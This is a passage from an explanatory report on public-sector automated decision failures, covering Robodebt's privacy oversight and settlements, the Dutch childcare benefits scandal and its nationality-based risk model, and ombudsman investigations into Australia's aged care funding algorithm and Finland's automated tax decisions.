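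Human Services ran its wage matching outside the Act, so the matching fell under the OAIC's voluntary *Guidelines on data matching in Australian Government administration*. The department said publicly that it followed the guidelines. They advise agencies to publish a protocol describing a matching program before it starts, but the department had not published its 2004 protocol.

The department did not follow the 2004 protocol or the guidelines. The protocol required it to destroy old matches and have staff review discrepancies by hand. Instead, the department stored the tax data and used at least some of the old matches to build its list of more than 860,000 cases. The guidelines gave an agency 90 days to decide whether to act on a match, but the department was holding matches several years old. It updated the protocol only in 2017, after reporters asked for it.

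The notice requirement in the 1990 Act would probably not have stopped Robodebt, because the scheme's letters also invited people to reply. A binding deadline for using or destroying matched data could have constrained the scheme much more, because its projected savings came from reviewing past years.

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which enforces privacy law, could still have investigated. It could have examined the matching program and whether the tax office had broken secrecy law by supplying the data without knowing how Human Services would use it. The Royal Commission thought the secrecy question was serious and that both agencies might also have breached the Privacy Act. The OAIC had received $4.7 million over four years to oversee a related expansion of Centrelink's data matching.

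The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) chose to carry out assessments, which are closer to audits than investigations. In an assessment, the OAIC cannot compel an agency to produce documents or make an enforceable ruling. Three of its assessments concerned Robodebt, and each covered a limited part of the privacy rules. The OAIC's own account, *Inquiry into Centrelink's compliance program* (2019), explains that the assessment of wage matching looked at the quality and correction of personal data. OAIC staff did the fieldwork for that assessment in December 2017, but the assessment report is dated September 2019, two months before the government stopped raising debts by income averaging alone.

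The assessment came close to identifying the central error. Australian privacy law requires agencies to take reasonable steps to ensure that data is accurate and relevant to the purpose they use it for. A yearly total can be accurate but useless for deciding what someone earned in one fortnight. The OAIC recommended that Human Services do more to check the tax data with its purpose in mind, and that it help people correct the figures before it calculated a debt. The department accepted all five recommendations but continued averaging income. The assessment also found that the department had not studied the program's effects on privacy when it began in 2004 or when Robodebt went online in 2016.

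The OAIC gave some reasons for its restraint. Between July 2016 and September 2019 it received only five enquiries and two privacy complaints about the scheme. It distinguished its own work on personal data from the Ombudsman's investigation of fairness and transparency, and it told the Commission that it preferred to help agencies comply voluntarily. The small number of complaints is a poor excuse, because the scheme was already a national controversy and people who received false debts had no particular reason to see them as a privacy problem. Leaving the broader questions to the Ombudsman is easier to defend, but the Ombudsman had accepted the department's word on whether the scheme was lawful.

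The Commission called the OAIC's approach "too muted to meet the circumstances" and its assessments "of little real consequence". It said it was judging with hindsight, and it made no findings against the two people who had led the office, both of whom had declined to give evidence.

### A court case the government could not make go away

In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton asked the Federal Court to review her Robodebt, and the department recalculated it within days. In March government lawyers told the department that she would probably win. It chose to use other evidence to reduce her debt to nothing, hoping that the case would end before the judge ruled on averaging. It had dealt with the tribunal's rulings in much the same way, one at a time. When Deanna Amato filed a similar case in June, the government again tried to avoid a ruling.

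The court cases forced officials to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser in court matters, whose advice they could not easily ignore. Social Services had already paid a law firm, Clayton Utz, for an opinion in 2018. The firm's draft advised that averaging was not permissible, but the department never asked for a final version and debts kept going out. The Solicitor-General's opinion of 24 September 2019 concluded that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady income through the relevant period. That opinion still took five weeks to reach the minister responsible.

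On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone. It then settled Amato's case and agreed to a court declaration that averaged data could not satisfy an official that a debt existed. Carney had reached essentially the same conclusion 32 months earlier. Because the government conceded the point, the scheme ended without a judge deciding a contested argument about it. The government gave way because it faced the prospect of a public ruling with authority over every other case.

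The bill grew in stages:

- In 2020 the government promised to refund debts based wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of almost $2,000 each, and cancelled a further $1.751 billion that people had not yet paid.
- It settled a class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. The Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021. Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* explains that the sum covered interest and included legal costs.
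- The lawyers appealed against that settlement in September 2024, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation. A Federal Court of Australia (2025) document puts the total at up to $548.5 million, including as much as $13.5 million for legal costs and $60 million for administration.

The court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share the compensation. The applicants had asked for $403.55 million of it to go towards claims, an average of about $3,200 each. Before the 2025 settlement, the Commission estimated that the scheme had saved the government $406 million, against a budgeted $4.8 billion, and had cost $971 million to run and wind up.

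### Would the new laws have made a difference?

The Administrative Review Tribunal's duty to publish significant decisions would almost certainly have covered Carney's ruling. Other claimants could then have quoted it, journalists could have reported it, and the Ombudsman's staff would have had a much better chance of finding it. This reform most directly addresses what went wrong, but it relies on the tribunal recognising when a dispute over one person's debt is an important case. An agency can also still comply with a ruling for one claimant and resist its implications for everyone else. The duty to give "due regard" to tribunal decisions was in force throughout Robodebt and did not prevent this.

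Under the 2025 amendments to the Ombudsman's powers, withholding the 2014 advice would clearly breach the duty to assist an investigation, and an investigator with remote access to the department's records might find the advice without asking for it. But the office already had powers to compel evidence in 2017 and did not use them to settle the legal question. It also received the advice before it published its report. No new rule requires the Ombudsman to say whether a scheme is lawful, or prevents a department from arguing that a report should leave that question out.

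The privacy regulator got the least attention. None of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) comes from its chapter on the information commissioner. The Commission asked the government to take legal advice on the data-matching exchanges between Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, and the tax office, and asked the two agencies to strengthen their own supervision of them. Brandon How, in *After Robodebt*, reported that the government had obtained advice that its current programs were lawful, had started a review of them, and was considering the Commission's proposal for a body to audit automated decisions.

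The 1990 Act still protects people only when an agency chooses to match data under it, and Services Australia has stopped doing so. The Australian National Audit Office examined that decision and found that the agency had neither recorded a reason nor sought legal advice.

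## What went wrong in the Dutch childcare benefits affair?

The Dutch tax authority reclaimed tens of thousands of euros from families because it read the law as cancelling a whole year's childcare benefit over a small fault in their paperwork. The paperwork often did have a gap, unlike in Robodebt, where the debts came from bad arithmetic. The highest administrative court accepted the authority's reading of the law for eight years. During part of that time, a machine-learning model chose which families to check, and it used nationality to choose them.

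### How a small shortfall became a large debt

The Dutch government pays part of the childcare costs for parents who work or study. About 583,000 households received this benefit when the country's privacy commission, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reported on it in 2020. Toeslagen, the benefits branch of the tax authority, pays the money in advance and settles the final amount the following year. Parents had to be able to show how many hours of care their child had received, what it had cost, and that they had paid every bill in full.

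Suppose a mother's childcare costs €12,000 a year and the benefit covers 85 per cent of it, or €10,200. She has to pay the other €1,800 herself but pays only €1,300, so the total paid is €11,500. Under the reading that Dutch lawyers call "all or nothing", she had no right to any benefit for that year and had to repay the full €10,200. If Toeslagen had given her 85 per cent of the €11,500, she would have had to repay €425.

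By 2013, some Toeslagen staff had concluded that reclaiming a full year's benefit over the slightest shortfall was disproportionate. Their plan to handle such cases differently came to nothing.

### What the model added

*Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the decision by the Dutch privacy commission, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, to fine the finance minister, describes a risk model that the benefits office, Toeslagen, began using in 2013. A self-learning algorithm scored applications on dozens of indicators, such as the number of children, to predict which applications contained errors. Staff then checked the high-risk applications by hand. From at least March 2016 until October 2018, one indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. In combination with other indicators, a foreign nationality raised the chance of a check.

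Toeslagen had added this indicator because of what its staff found in earlier checks, which is a poor reason. If staff had been checking foreign families more often or more strictly, they would have found more faults among them even if all families made mistakes at the same rate. A model trained on those results would keep sending staff back to foreign families. Checking a random sample of applications would have shown whether the difference was real. The minister later conceded that the indicator had lacked a proper, objective basis.

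The model selected files for officials to check but did not itself cancel benefits. The repayment rule determined how much a family had to repay if its file contained a fault. The two effects can be separated in a hypothetical example of 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch families who have all fallen €500 short, like the mother above. A model sends 2 per cent of the Dutch families and 6 per cent of the others for checking.

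| | 1,000 Dutch families | 1,000 non-Dutch families |
|---|---|---|
| Families checked | 20 | 60 |
| Total reclaimed under "all or nothing" | €204,000 | €612,000 |
| Total reclaimed in proportion to the shortfall | €8,500 | €25,500 |

Removing nationality from this model would bring non-Dutch families' total repayments down to the level of Dutch families', but every family caught would still repay 24 times too much. A proportional rule would reduce both groups' repayments, but non-Dutch families would still repay three times as much in total as Dutch families. An appeal against the debt could address only the repayment rule, not how the family was selected for a check.

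The model cannot explain the whole affair. The courts had accepted "all or nothing" by 2011, two years before the model existed. Staff also discriminated without it when they searched databases by nationality in organised fraud investigations from 2013 until 2019. Human investigators acting on tips picked out the best-known group of victims.

### The ombudsman and the 232 families

In 2012 and 2013, Toeslagen received tips about possible abuse at a childminding agency, a business that matches parents with people who look after children at home. A specialist fraud team studied the tips, and in November 2013 inspectors made surprise visits to 20 childminders and found incomplete records. They advised inviting each parent to come in with their papers.

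*Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("fair play, not a power play"), the National Ombudsman's investigation by van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder (2017), describes what Toeslagen did instead. On 9 July 2014, Toeslagen entered an end date of 1 September in its system for all of the agency's roughly 232 families. It wrote to tell them that the benefit would stop, and asked for evidence about a week later. The law required Toeslagen to ask for documents first, then send a reminder, suspend payment if there was a concrete suspicion, and end the benefit only after establishing that the family had no right to it. Toeslagen explained that it had wanted to prevent parents from "creating" evidence.

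Many parents could not afford childcare without the benefit and stopped paying for it. Under the repayment rule, Toeslagen then held that because of this shortfall they had also lost their right to the benefit for the first eight months of the year, and it reclaimed that money in the autumn.

When parents applied again, ordinary rule-based software rejected any new application starting on 1 September, because it had recorded that date as the end of the old entitlement. Toeslagen said it would have accepted an application starting on 2 September, which the families' lawyer disputed. Toeslagen deliberately did not tell parents about this option, because it doubted their existing claims. The families filed 390 objections, and Toeslagen decided 41 per cent of them an average of 18 months after the legal deadline.

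That lawyer complained to the Ombudsman in February 2016 about seven late objections from three clients and pointed out that many other parents had the same problem. The Ombudsman then investigated the whole group and published his report in August 2017. He found the treatment of the families disproportionate and recommended that Toeslagen follow the legal order of steps, tell people which documents were missing, apologise and offer compensation, and reassess the objections it had rejected.

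The tax authority (Belastingdienst) replied three months later in *Uw rapport "Geen powerplay maar fair play"* (2017). It had already changed its procedures in July 2016, and it agreed to explain its decisions better and reassess old cases. But it apologised only to parents whose objection or appeal succeeded, and it offered no general compensation, only the right to file a claim for damages. It also said that about half of the families still had no right to the benefit after reassessment. That figure is not good evidence of widespread abuse, because the reassessments still required parents to meet every condition for the benefit, and the courts had not yet abandoned the "all or nothing" approach.

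Officials were worried about apologising. A month after the Ombudsman's report, they sent the state secretary, the junior minister responsible, a note on the legal consequences of apologies, *Rapport Nationale ombudsman over gastouderopvang* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2017). *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (Belastingdienst, 2018) records that the Ombudsman had to ask again in April 2018 about apologies and the number of objections.

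The Dutch Ombudsman got the facts right and stated them plainly, unlike his Australian counterpart on Robodebt in the same year, but he could not make Toeslagen pay compensation. His four recommendations also left out the repayment rule, the risk model and nationality, although he noted that a 2016 investigation had found similar harshness towards 3,745 families who received a different benefit.

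### Eight years of "all or nothing" in court

Dutch benefit claimants appeal to the administrative judges of a district court and then to the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, whose rulings are final. In March 2017 the division condemned the way Toeslagen had stopped one family's benefit. It held that the family was entitled to the benefit for January to August 2014 because they had paid for all their childcare in those months. But until 23 October 2019 it kept the "all or nothing" approach for parents who could prove only part of their payments.

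After the scandal, the division examined its own record in Raad van State's *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021). It concluded that from 2011 it had accepted Toeslagen's reading of the law and kept to it for too long. That reading suited cases in which parents could account for none of the money, but not those in which they could account for part of it. Applying a single strict rule had made rulings consistent, but that consistency later stopped judges from ruling proportionately when a parent's fault was small. The division said it could and should have changed its position earlier, and apologised to the parents for failing to protect them.

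The division also concluded that its judges had to examine more critically whether an agency's information was correct and complete. When the parties are as unequal as a parent and the tax authority, it said, judges should help the citizen, if necessary by investigating the facts themselves. Until judges have seen the full range of cases, they should decide case by case rather than lay down a general rule. The division noted that since about 2015 it had been reviewing government decisions more closely in other areas, such as gas extraction and the closing of homes, but not in childcare benefit cases.

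The division's chairman led this exercise, although outside academics and lawyers supervised it, and the division did not reopen closed cases. Its central admission is still strong evidence because courts rarely say they failed the people before them. Lower court practice also supports it. *Mens of computer* (Bolhuis, 2021) found that most administrative judges saw little room to depart from the strict line, even when they thought the result disproportionate. It also found that a small minority, mainly in Rotterdam and The Hague, did depart from it, so a different reading was available before 2019.

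In Australia, tribunal members had rejected Robodebt's method in rulings that almost nobody had access to. The Dutch court had the authority to correct every case at once, but for eight years its rulings spread the mistake.

### The fines of 2021 and 2022

The privacy commission received a tip in April 2017 that Toeslagen might be recording whether applicants had a second nationality. It opened an investigation on its own initiative and reported in July 2020 that Toeslagen had used nationality unlawfully in three ways. Toeslagen did not need the data for its work, and it could have used something less intrusive in the model. The model and the fraud searches were also discriminatory, because they treated people differently by nationality without an objective justification.

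The minister accepted the findings in September 2020, but the privacy commission did not impose the €2.75 million fine until November 2021. The commission said it lacked the staff to decide on a sanction sooner, according to the trade publication Computable. In April 2022 it imposed a second fine, of €3.7 million, for a blacklist called FSV, in which the tax authority registered suspected fraud.

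| What the tax authority did | When | Fine | Time from start to fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the second nationality of Dutch citizens | January 2014 to June 2020 | Part of €2.75 million | Almost 8 years |
| Used nationality in the risk model | March 2016 to October 2018 | Part of €2.75 million | More than 5 years |
| Used nationality to look for organised fraud | 2013 to June 2019 | Part of €2.75 million | About 8 years |
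| Kept the FSV blacklist | November 2013 to February 2020 | €3.7 million | More than 8 years |

The blacklist covered at least 244,273 people and 30,000 businesses. Staff consulted it when building risk models and deciding whether to fine people over tax or benefit debts. *Tax Administration fined for fraud 'black list'*, published by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy commissions, lists the six parts of the penalty. The largest, €1 million, was for having no legal basis for the list. Another €750,000 was for incorrect and outdated entries, and €450,000 was for waiting more than a year to ask the Tax Administration's own privacy supervisor about the risks.

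The commission exposed discrimination that the Ombudsman's recommendations and the court's rulings had not addressed. It could also bind a minister. But every practice had ended before it imposed a fine, and one part of the state paid the fine to another.

### How the affair came out

Kinderombudsman (2018), a set of letters from the Children's Ombudsman, names the families' lawyer as Eva González-Pérez. She did more than anyone else to start the process, taking cases to court, complaining to the Ombudsman and then approaching the Children's Ombudsman. In July 2018 the Children's Ombudsman asked the tax authority how it had weighed the children's interests, and the authority replied that the law did not make those interests a criterion for childcare benefit.

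Members of parliament, particularly Pieter Omtzigt of the Christian Democrats and Renske Leijten of the Socialist Party, kept asking questions. Omtzigt told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, that the suspicions behind the 2014 stop dated from 2011 and had been cleared up by 2013. In another debate there, a member counted six sets of parliamentary questions and two ombudsman reports before the tax authority apologised. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL obtained internal documents and showed that the problem went far beyond one childminding agency.

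*Unprecedented Injustice*, the report of a parliamentary inquiry published in December 2020, found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed the cabinet, the parliament that had passed the law and the administrative courts. Van Ettekoven (2021), chairman of the Council of State's judicial division, called it decidedly unusual for a parliamentary committee to judge the highest administrative court, but his division began examining its own role soon afterwards. The government resigned in January 2021. *Blind to People and the Law*, the February 2024 report of a broader inquiry into fraud policy, again criticised all three branches of the state and warned that a similar scandal could happen because the underlying patterns had not changed.

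### Compensation in 2026

Some 69,000 people applied for redress, and the government recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims. According to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026), all the recognised victims had received a full assessment and at least €30,000 each by February 2026. About 7,400 had objected to the outcome. According to government answers to the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2026), the whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, more than a thousand times the total of the two privacy fines.

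Parents who lost more, such as a house or a job, can claim additional damages, but these claims are slow to settle. In March, Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) counted about 19,000 claims, of which 3,300 had led to compensation. One committee would have needed another 15 years to clear its queue of 9,000 parents, so the government asked them to switch to faster routes that pay standard amounts. The largest concern is a foundation called SGH, which was settling about 300 claims a month in September, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). It needs to settle at least 675 a month to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. At the September rate, it would settle about 4,500 in the remaining 15 months, less than half of the roughly 10,000 needed.

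After taking too much from families over small faults, the state paid recognised victims at least €30,000, however small the harm. This minimum payment caused a new problem. Seven people involved in the assessments told the newspaper NRC that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). Senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases delayed help for people whom the state had harmed. The ministry will not ask for the money back.

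Sandra Palmen, the state secretary in charge of redress, previously worked as a legal specialist at Toeslagen. In March 2017 she wrote a memo there that sharply criticised its treatment of the families, but her superiors did not act on it.

The courts are still deciding who counts as a victim. On 25 November 2026 the district court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent. Members of parliament van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti questioned the government about the ruling a week later (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026). The opinion site De Dagelijkse Standaard reports that the court, relying on the UN children's rights convention, found that the state had taken too little account of the children's interests (*Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*). The Children's Ombudsman had made the same argument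 to the tax authority eight years earlier. The court treated the family as an exceptional case, so other children will have to prove their own cases.

### The algorithm coordination unit

In January 2023 the privacy commission opened a department to coordinate the oversight of algorithms. It gathers warnings about risks from different sectors, helps other regulators agree on how to interpret the rules, and publishes regular reports on AI and algorithms in the Netherlands. It did not replace those regulators or gain authority over them. Its two main reports in 2025 looked closely at companion chatbots and at software that claims to recognise emotions, neither of which is closely related to benefits decisions.

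The best argument for such a unit is what happened between March and August 2017, when the Council of State condemned the way Toeslagen had stopped a family's benefit, the privacy commission received its tip about nationality, and the Ombudsman reported on the 232 families. Each body knew about part of the same scandal. A unit that collected such warnings could have connected them two years before the court changed its position, if the other bodies had shared what they knew. It would still have needed investigators to follow up the warnings.

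The commission has also supervised the tax authority more intensively since mid-2024, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *BSN in betalingskenmerken en vorderingsnummers* (2026). In August 2025 it asked the authority for a plan to test its selection tools against the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie* (2025). Toeslagen had removed nationality from the childcare model almost seven years earlier.

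## What can an ombudsman's investigation uncover and change?

In 2017, the Dutch and Australian ombudsmen each investigated a harmful benefits system, and both systems continued for another two years. An ombudsman can trace a few complaints to the fault that caused them, which a tribunal seldom can, but the agency then has to agree to fix it. Since Robodebt, the Australian system, the Commonwealth Ombudsman has tried several times to get faults fixed this way, most recently in software that decides how much home care older people receive.

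### From one complaint to everyone affected

Suppose that Moira Kemp, the invented claimant whose late wages a program counted in the wrong month, complains to an ombudsman. An investigator who looks only at her file may get her benefit restored and close the case. But if the investigator searches earlier complaints and finds eleven other people whose employers paid them late, the pattern suggests that the program is at fault. The ombudsman can then open an own-motion investigation and demand the program's rules and a list of every benefit it stopped after a late payment. The list would show how many people lost money, including people who never complained. The ombudsman can publish the findings and, a year later, ask whether the agency has paid the arrears.

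Australia's benefits agency unlawfully split wages between benefit fortnights from about 2003 to December 2020, according to Austaxpolicy's *Ombudsman releases second investigation report*. Pay periods rarely match benefit fortnights. If a woman earned $800 in a pay period that fell half in one benefit fortnight and half in the next, the agency could count $400 in each, even if she had worked every shift in the first. The Ombudsman published a statement on the lawfulness of the practice in August 2023, then opened a second investigation into how government agencies were handling the debts and decisions it had affected.

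The office had left legality out of both its Robodebt reports, so its willingness to address it in 2023 was a real change. Complaints, though, had been a poor way of detecting the fault. The practice lasted about 17 years and had already ended when the Ombudsman published his statement, so his work could only help people with old debts.

The next investigation concerned a scheme that was still running, Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or other requirements and can cancel their payments. The office investigates in private and rarely announces that it has started, but Iain Anderson, the Ombudsman, announced this investigation in the public interest, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman launches investigation on Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). His first report appeared in August 2025. Brookes, in *Compliance tech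 automated unlawful payment cancellations*, reports that the agencies had wrongly cancelled more than 1,000 jobseekers' payments because they had not updated their procedures and software after a change in the law. Anderson called their actions "contrary to the law".

Checking the program against its own specification would have missed this fault, because the program was still correctly applying the old rule. In its 2017 Robodebt report, the Ombudsman had made the mistake of relying on that kind of check. This time the office compared the agencies' actions with the current statute.

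The employment department accepted all the recommendations in the first report, according to DEWR's *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report*. A second report followed that December, and the department accepted the recommendations that applied to it (DEWR, *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report*, 2025). The department had also commissioned a legal review of the scheme and an independent review of its computer system.

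### How the Integrated Assessment Tool sets a budget

Support at Home, the Australian program that pays for care in older people's own homes, began on 1 November 2025. An assessor interviews each applicant and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, which includes 11 established clinical tests for use as needed. One algorithm then sets the applicant's funding level, and another sets their priority for a place. Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* puts funding at $10,731 a year for level one, rising to $78,106 for level eight. A result one level too low can cost someone between $5,300 and $20,000 a year.

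The funding algorithm works in three layers, according to papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law. For a man of 84 who cannot shower or cook without help, the first layer records what he can and cannot do. The second assesses how well his needs are already being met, for instance by a daughter who cooks for him. The third adds "compounding factors", which make his situation more complicated than that of people with similar abilities and help.

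*Aged care single assessment system*, a report by Australia's national audit office (ANAO), describes the algorithm as rules-based. This fits the first two layers, which the Aged Care Rules 2025 set out. The third layer consists of regression equations, which add up factors using weights estimated from data, and the Rules do not contain these equations. Someone with a copy of the Rules could therefore follow most of the calculation for the 84-year-old man but could not finish it. In this respect the tool resembles a simple learned model.

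The tool's critics also question what the algorithm was trained to predict. Ideally, its developers would have assessed many people, recorded the care each one received and checked whether that care produced good results. Hindustan Times found no public evidence that they had done this. Instead, experts used each person's assessment answers to estimate how much support they would need. Even an algorithm that reproduced those estimates perfectly would repeat the experts' mistakes, and experts can disagree about the same answers.

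### Why assessors had to accept the result

The Aged Care Act requires the people who approve funding levels to use the criteria, methods or procedures in the Rules. The department took this to mean that they could approve only the ongoing home support level the algorithm produced. Just before the program began, it told assessment organisations that assessors who wanted to recommend ongoing support at home had to accept the algorithm's result. It allowed no exception for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people.

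The software still had an override button. Assessors were allowed to use it to recommend residential care or short-term help, such as end-of-life care, but not to move someone from level three to level four. The button also worked in cases where the department considered an override unlawful, and the department planned to monitor it and raise improper use with the organisations that employed the assessors.

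The government had decided to remove the broader override as part of the 2024–25 budget, according to The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*. The government's argument deserves some weight. Money for aged care is limited, and if assessors can change the result, two people with the same needs may receive different amounts because one has a more generous assessor.

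But the government's own consultants had been more cautious. In a three-month trial that began in April 2023, assessors used the tool for 22,002 assessments. The department asked the consulting firm Taylor Fry whether the data was good enough to build a funding system on. The firm mainly considered a system that would run alongside existing funding decisions, and advised running such systems for a period without affecting anyone's funding. An important condition of its opinion was the possibility that a person would make the final decision. The firm was not asked whether the software could replace that person.

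Taylor Fry also found gaps in the data. Assessors had used the depression test and both incontinence tests with fewer than 3 per cent of participants, probably because few people met the conditions for using them. They had seldom used the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. Evidence about some conditions therefore came from far fewer than the full 22,000 assessments.

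### Thousands of dollars, hundreds of reviews

An applicant who disagrees with the result has 28 days to ask the department to review it. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, counted 989 requests between November 2025 and about early June 2026, roughly ten times the monthly rate in the 2024–25 financial year, which had 170 requests in total.

By early June the department had closed 606 of these requests. It had changed 132 decisions and confirmed 92, while 215 people had withdrawn and 102 requests had no legal standing. These categories leave 65 closed requests unexplained. The changed decisions made up 22 per cent of all closed requests, and 59 per cent of those in which the department either changed or confirmed the decision. An earlier count, reported in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, was 24 changed decisions out of 181, or 13 per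 cent.

As with tribunal appeals, these percentages do not measure the error rate. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, so if the pace was similar afterwards, fewer than one applicant in a hundred asked for a review. The reviews were also limited in scope because, as Liao explains, assessors can change the information that goes into the system, but the algorithm still decides the funding. A review could correct a wrong answer about the man's daughter, but it would be much less useful if every answer was right and the algorithm gave too little weight to his condition.

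### What Anderson found

In mid-April 2026 the Ombudsman announced an investigation of the automated aged care assessment tool. The Australian Human Rights Commission welcomed it (*Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026). Critics objected that the office was looking into complaints about the algorithm without directly investigating the algorithm (HelloCare, *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool*, 2026).

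Anderson's 104-page report, published on 26 October 2026, concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). He was especially harsh about officials' grasp of the law, writing that they had set up legal rules without understanding important parts of them and might still not understand them, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*.

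This would have been hard to establish through a freedom of information request. The papers the department released show that officials discussed overrides in October 2025, but legal advice and much of the internal debate were blacked out. An Ombudsman investigating an agency can compel it to hand over both.

The report also undermined the department's evidence that it had tested the tool. The department had cited the 2023 trial and the assessments of 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the algorithm. Anderson pointed out that the trials and consultations covered earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, the government's public information had suggested that they covered the current model. Senators had already learned part of this by questioning officials, who admitted that nobody had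 consulted the public on the final algorithm.

Anderson called the tool a "technological black box" because the public could not find out how an assessor's answers turned into a funding level. A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". Both could be right, since a regression equation is easy to examine, but only for someone who has a copy. The department did not publish information about the funding algorithm until 6 October 2026, and Anderson said it was still unclear whether outside experts could use that information to reproduce people's results.

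He found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission. One was that agencies that automate decisions should offer a way to seek review, explain the process in plain language and publish their rules and algorithms. The department knew about this recommendation before the launch, because the official's email had discussed it. The other recommendation was to set up a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The second criticism is a little harsh on the department, since creating such a body is a matter for the government as a whole.

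The department pays outside organisations to carry out assessments, under five-year contracts worth $1.5 billion. The investigation also found that it had not enforced the quality checks in those contracts or verified that every assessor held the required clinical qualifications. This weakens the department's argument that assessors' clinical judgement shapes the result through the answers they enter. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) adds that the department had made too little use of complaints to find faults in the system.

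One complaint in the report concerned the priority algorithm, which received much less public attention than the funding algorithm. It came from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease. Despite her considerable needs, the system gave her an expected wait of ten to eleven months. A long wait can be as harmful as a low budget to someone whose condition is getting worse quickly.

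### What the investigation did not test

The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often people received a wrong one. Orange City Life reports that Anderson considered many results inappropriate, but he based that judgement on the cases and concerns people had raised. His evidence is strong on how the department designed, explained and supervised the system, but it cannot show whether the tool allocates money better or worse than assessors did before.

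A clinical test would be fairly simple. Two experienced clinicians could separately assess a random sample of applicants without seeing the algorithm's results. If the clinicians agreed with each other on 80 per cent of funding levels and with the algorithm on 78 per cent, an override might add little except variation between assessors. If they agreed with the algorithm on only 50 per cent, and it usually gave people less, it would be underfunding applicants, a possibility Hindustan Times raises. The comparison between the two clinicians is essential because critics could otherwise blame the algorithm for cases on which experts disagree.

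HelloCare's critics were therefore partly right in April. The Ombudsman's staff examined the rules and documents around the algorithm in depth but left its accuracy to an independent evaluation.

### The government's response

Anderson made ten recommendations. The most important was to change the law so that assessors with the power to approve funding could replace a result that was clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. He also asked for an independent review, a fuller examination of the legislation and the rules behind the algorithm, clearer explanations of how to challenge a result, and stronger audits.

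The department "noted" the recommendation on overrides, which does not commit it to act, and pointed instead to a narrower process for complex cases. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027 and has announced an independent review of how the system sets funding and priority. The reviewer's report should reach Parliament in the first half of 2027. According to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm*, the government will spend $18.1 million to review and refine the algorithm.

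The government had made several concessions before the Ombudsman published anything.

| Date in 2026 | What the government did | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June | Announced a faster route for people with motor neurone disease | The tool had repeatedly failed to recognise urgent cases |
| July | Announced that assessors could refer doubtful results to the department | The Senate had passed an opposition bill to restore overrides |
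| 6 October | Published information about the funding algorithm | The Ombudsman's investigation was almost six months old |
| 16 October | Announced closer review of some decisions | The Ombudsman's report was ten days from publication |

Parliament probably deserves most of the credit for the July change. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, describes the minister as "cornered" after the Senate vote, which the governing Labor party had opposed. The October steps are more likely to reflect the investigation. The Ombudsman must let an agency respond before he publishes criticism of it, so the department would have known about the criticism in advance. This notice can lead an agency to make some changes even when it resists the main recommendation, but it also gives the agency time to announce a weaker remedy before the Ombudsman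 publishes.

Anderson doubted that referring cases to the department was enough, and proposed letting the person who approves the funding correct the result directly. When assessors refer a case, the applicant has to wait for someone else, and only cases that meet the department's conditions qualify. Yesil (2026) reported on 29 November, in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, that a Senate committee had also called for an immediate change in the law to allow overrides.

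### Finland's tax decisions

In Finland, an ombudsman's criticism of automation helped to change the law. In November 2019 the Parliamentary Ombudsman's office found that the tax administration's automated decisions lacked the legal basis that the constitution requires for any use of public power. It was also unclear which official was responsible for them. The objection applied to every automated decision, so the office did not have to show that the software got people's tax wrong.

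Parliament passed general rules on automated decisions that took effect in May 2023. An agency may automate a decision only if the case needs no individual judgement, and the software must apply rules that people have written in advance. The person affected must be able to ask for reconsideration free of charge, unless the agency has granted everything they asked for. Agencies must also test and document a system and formally decide to put it into use.

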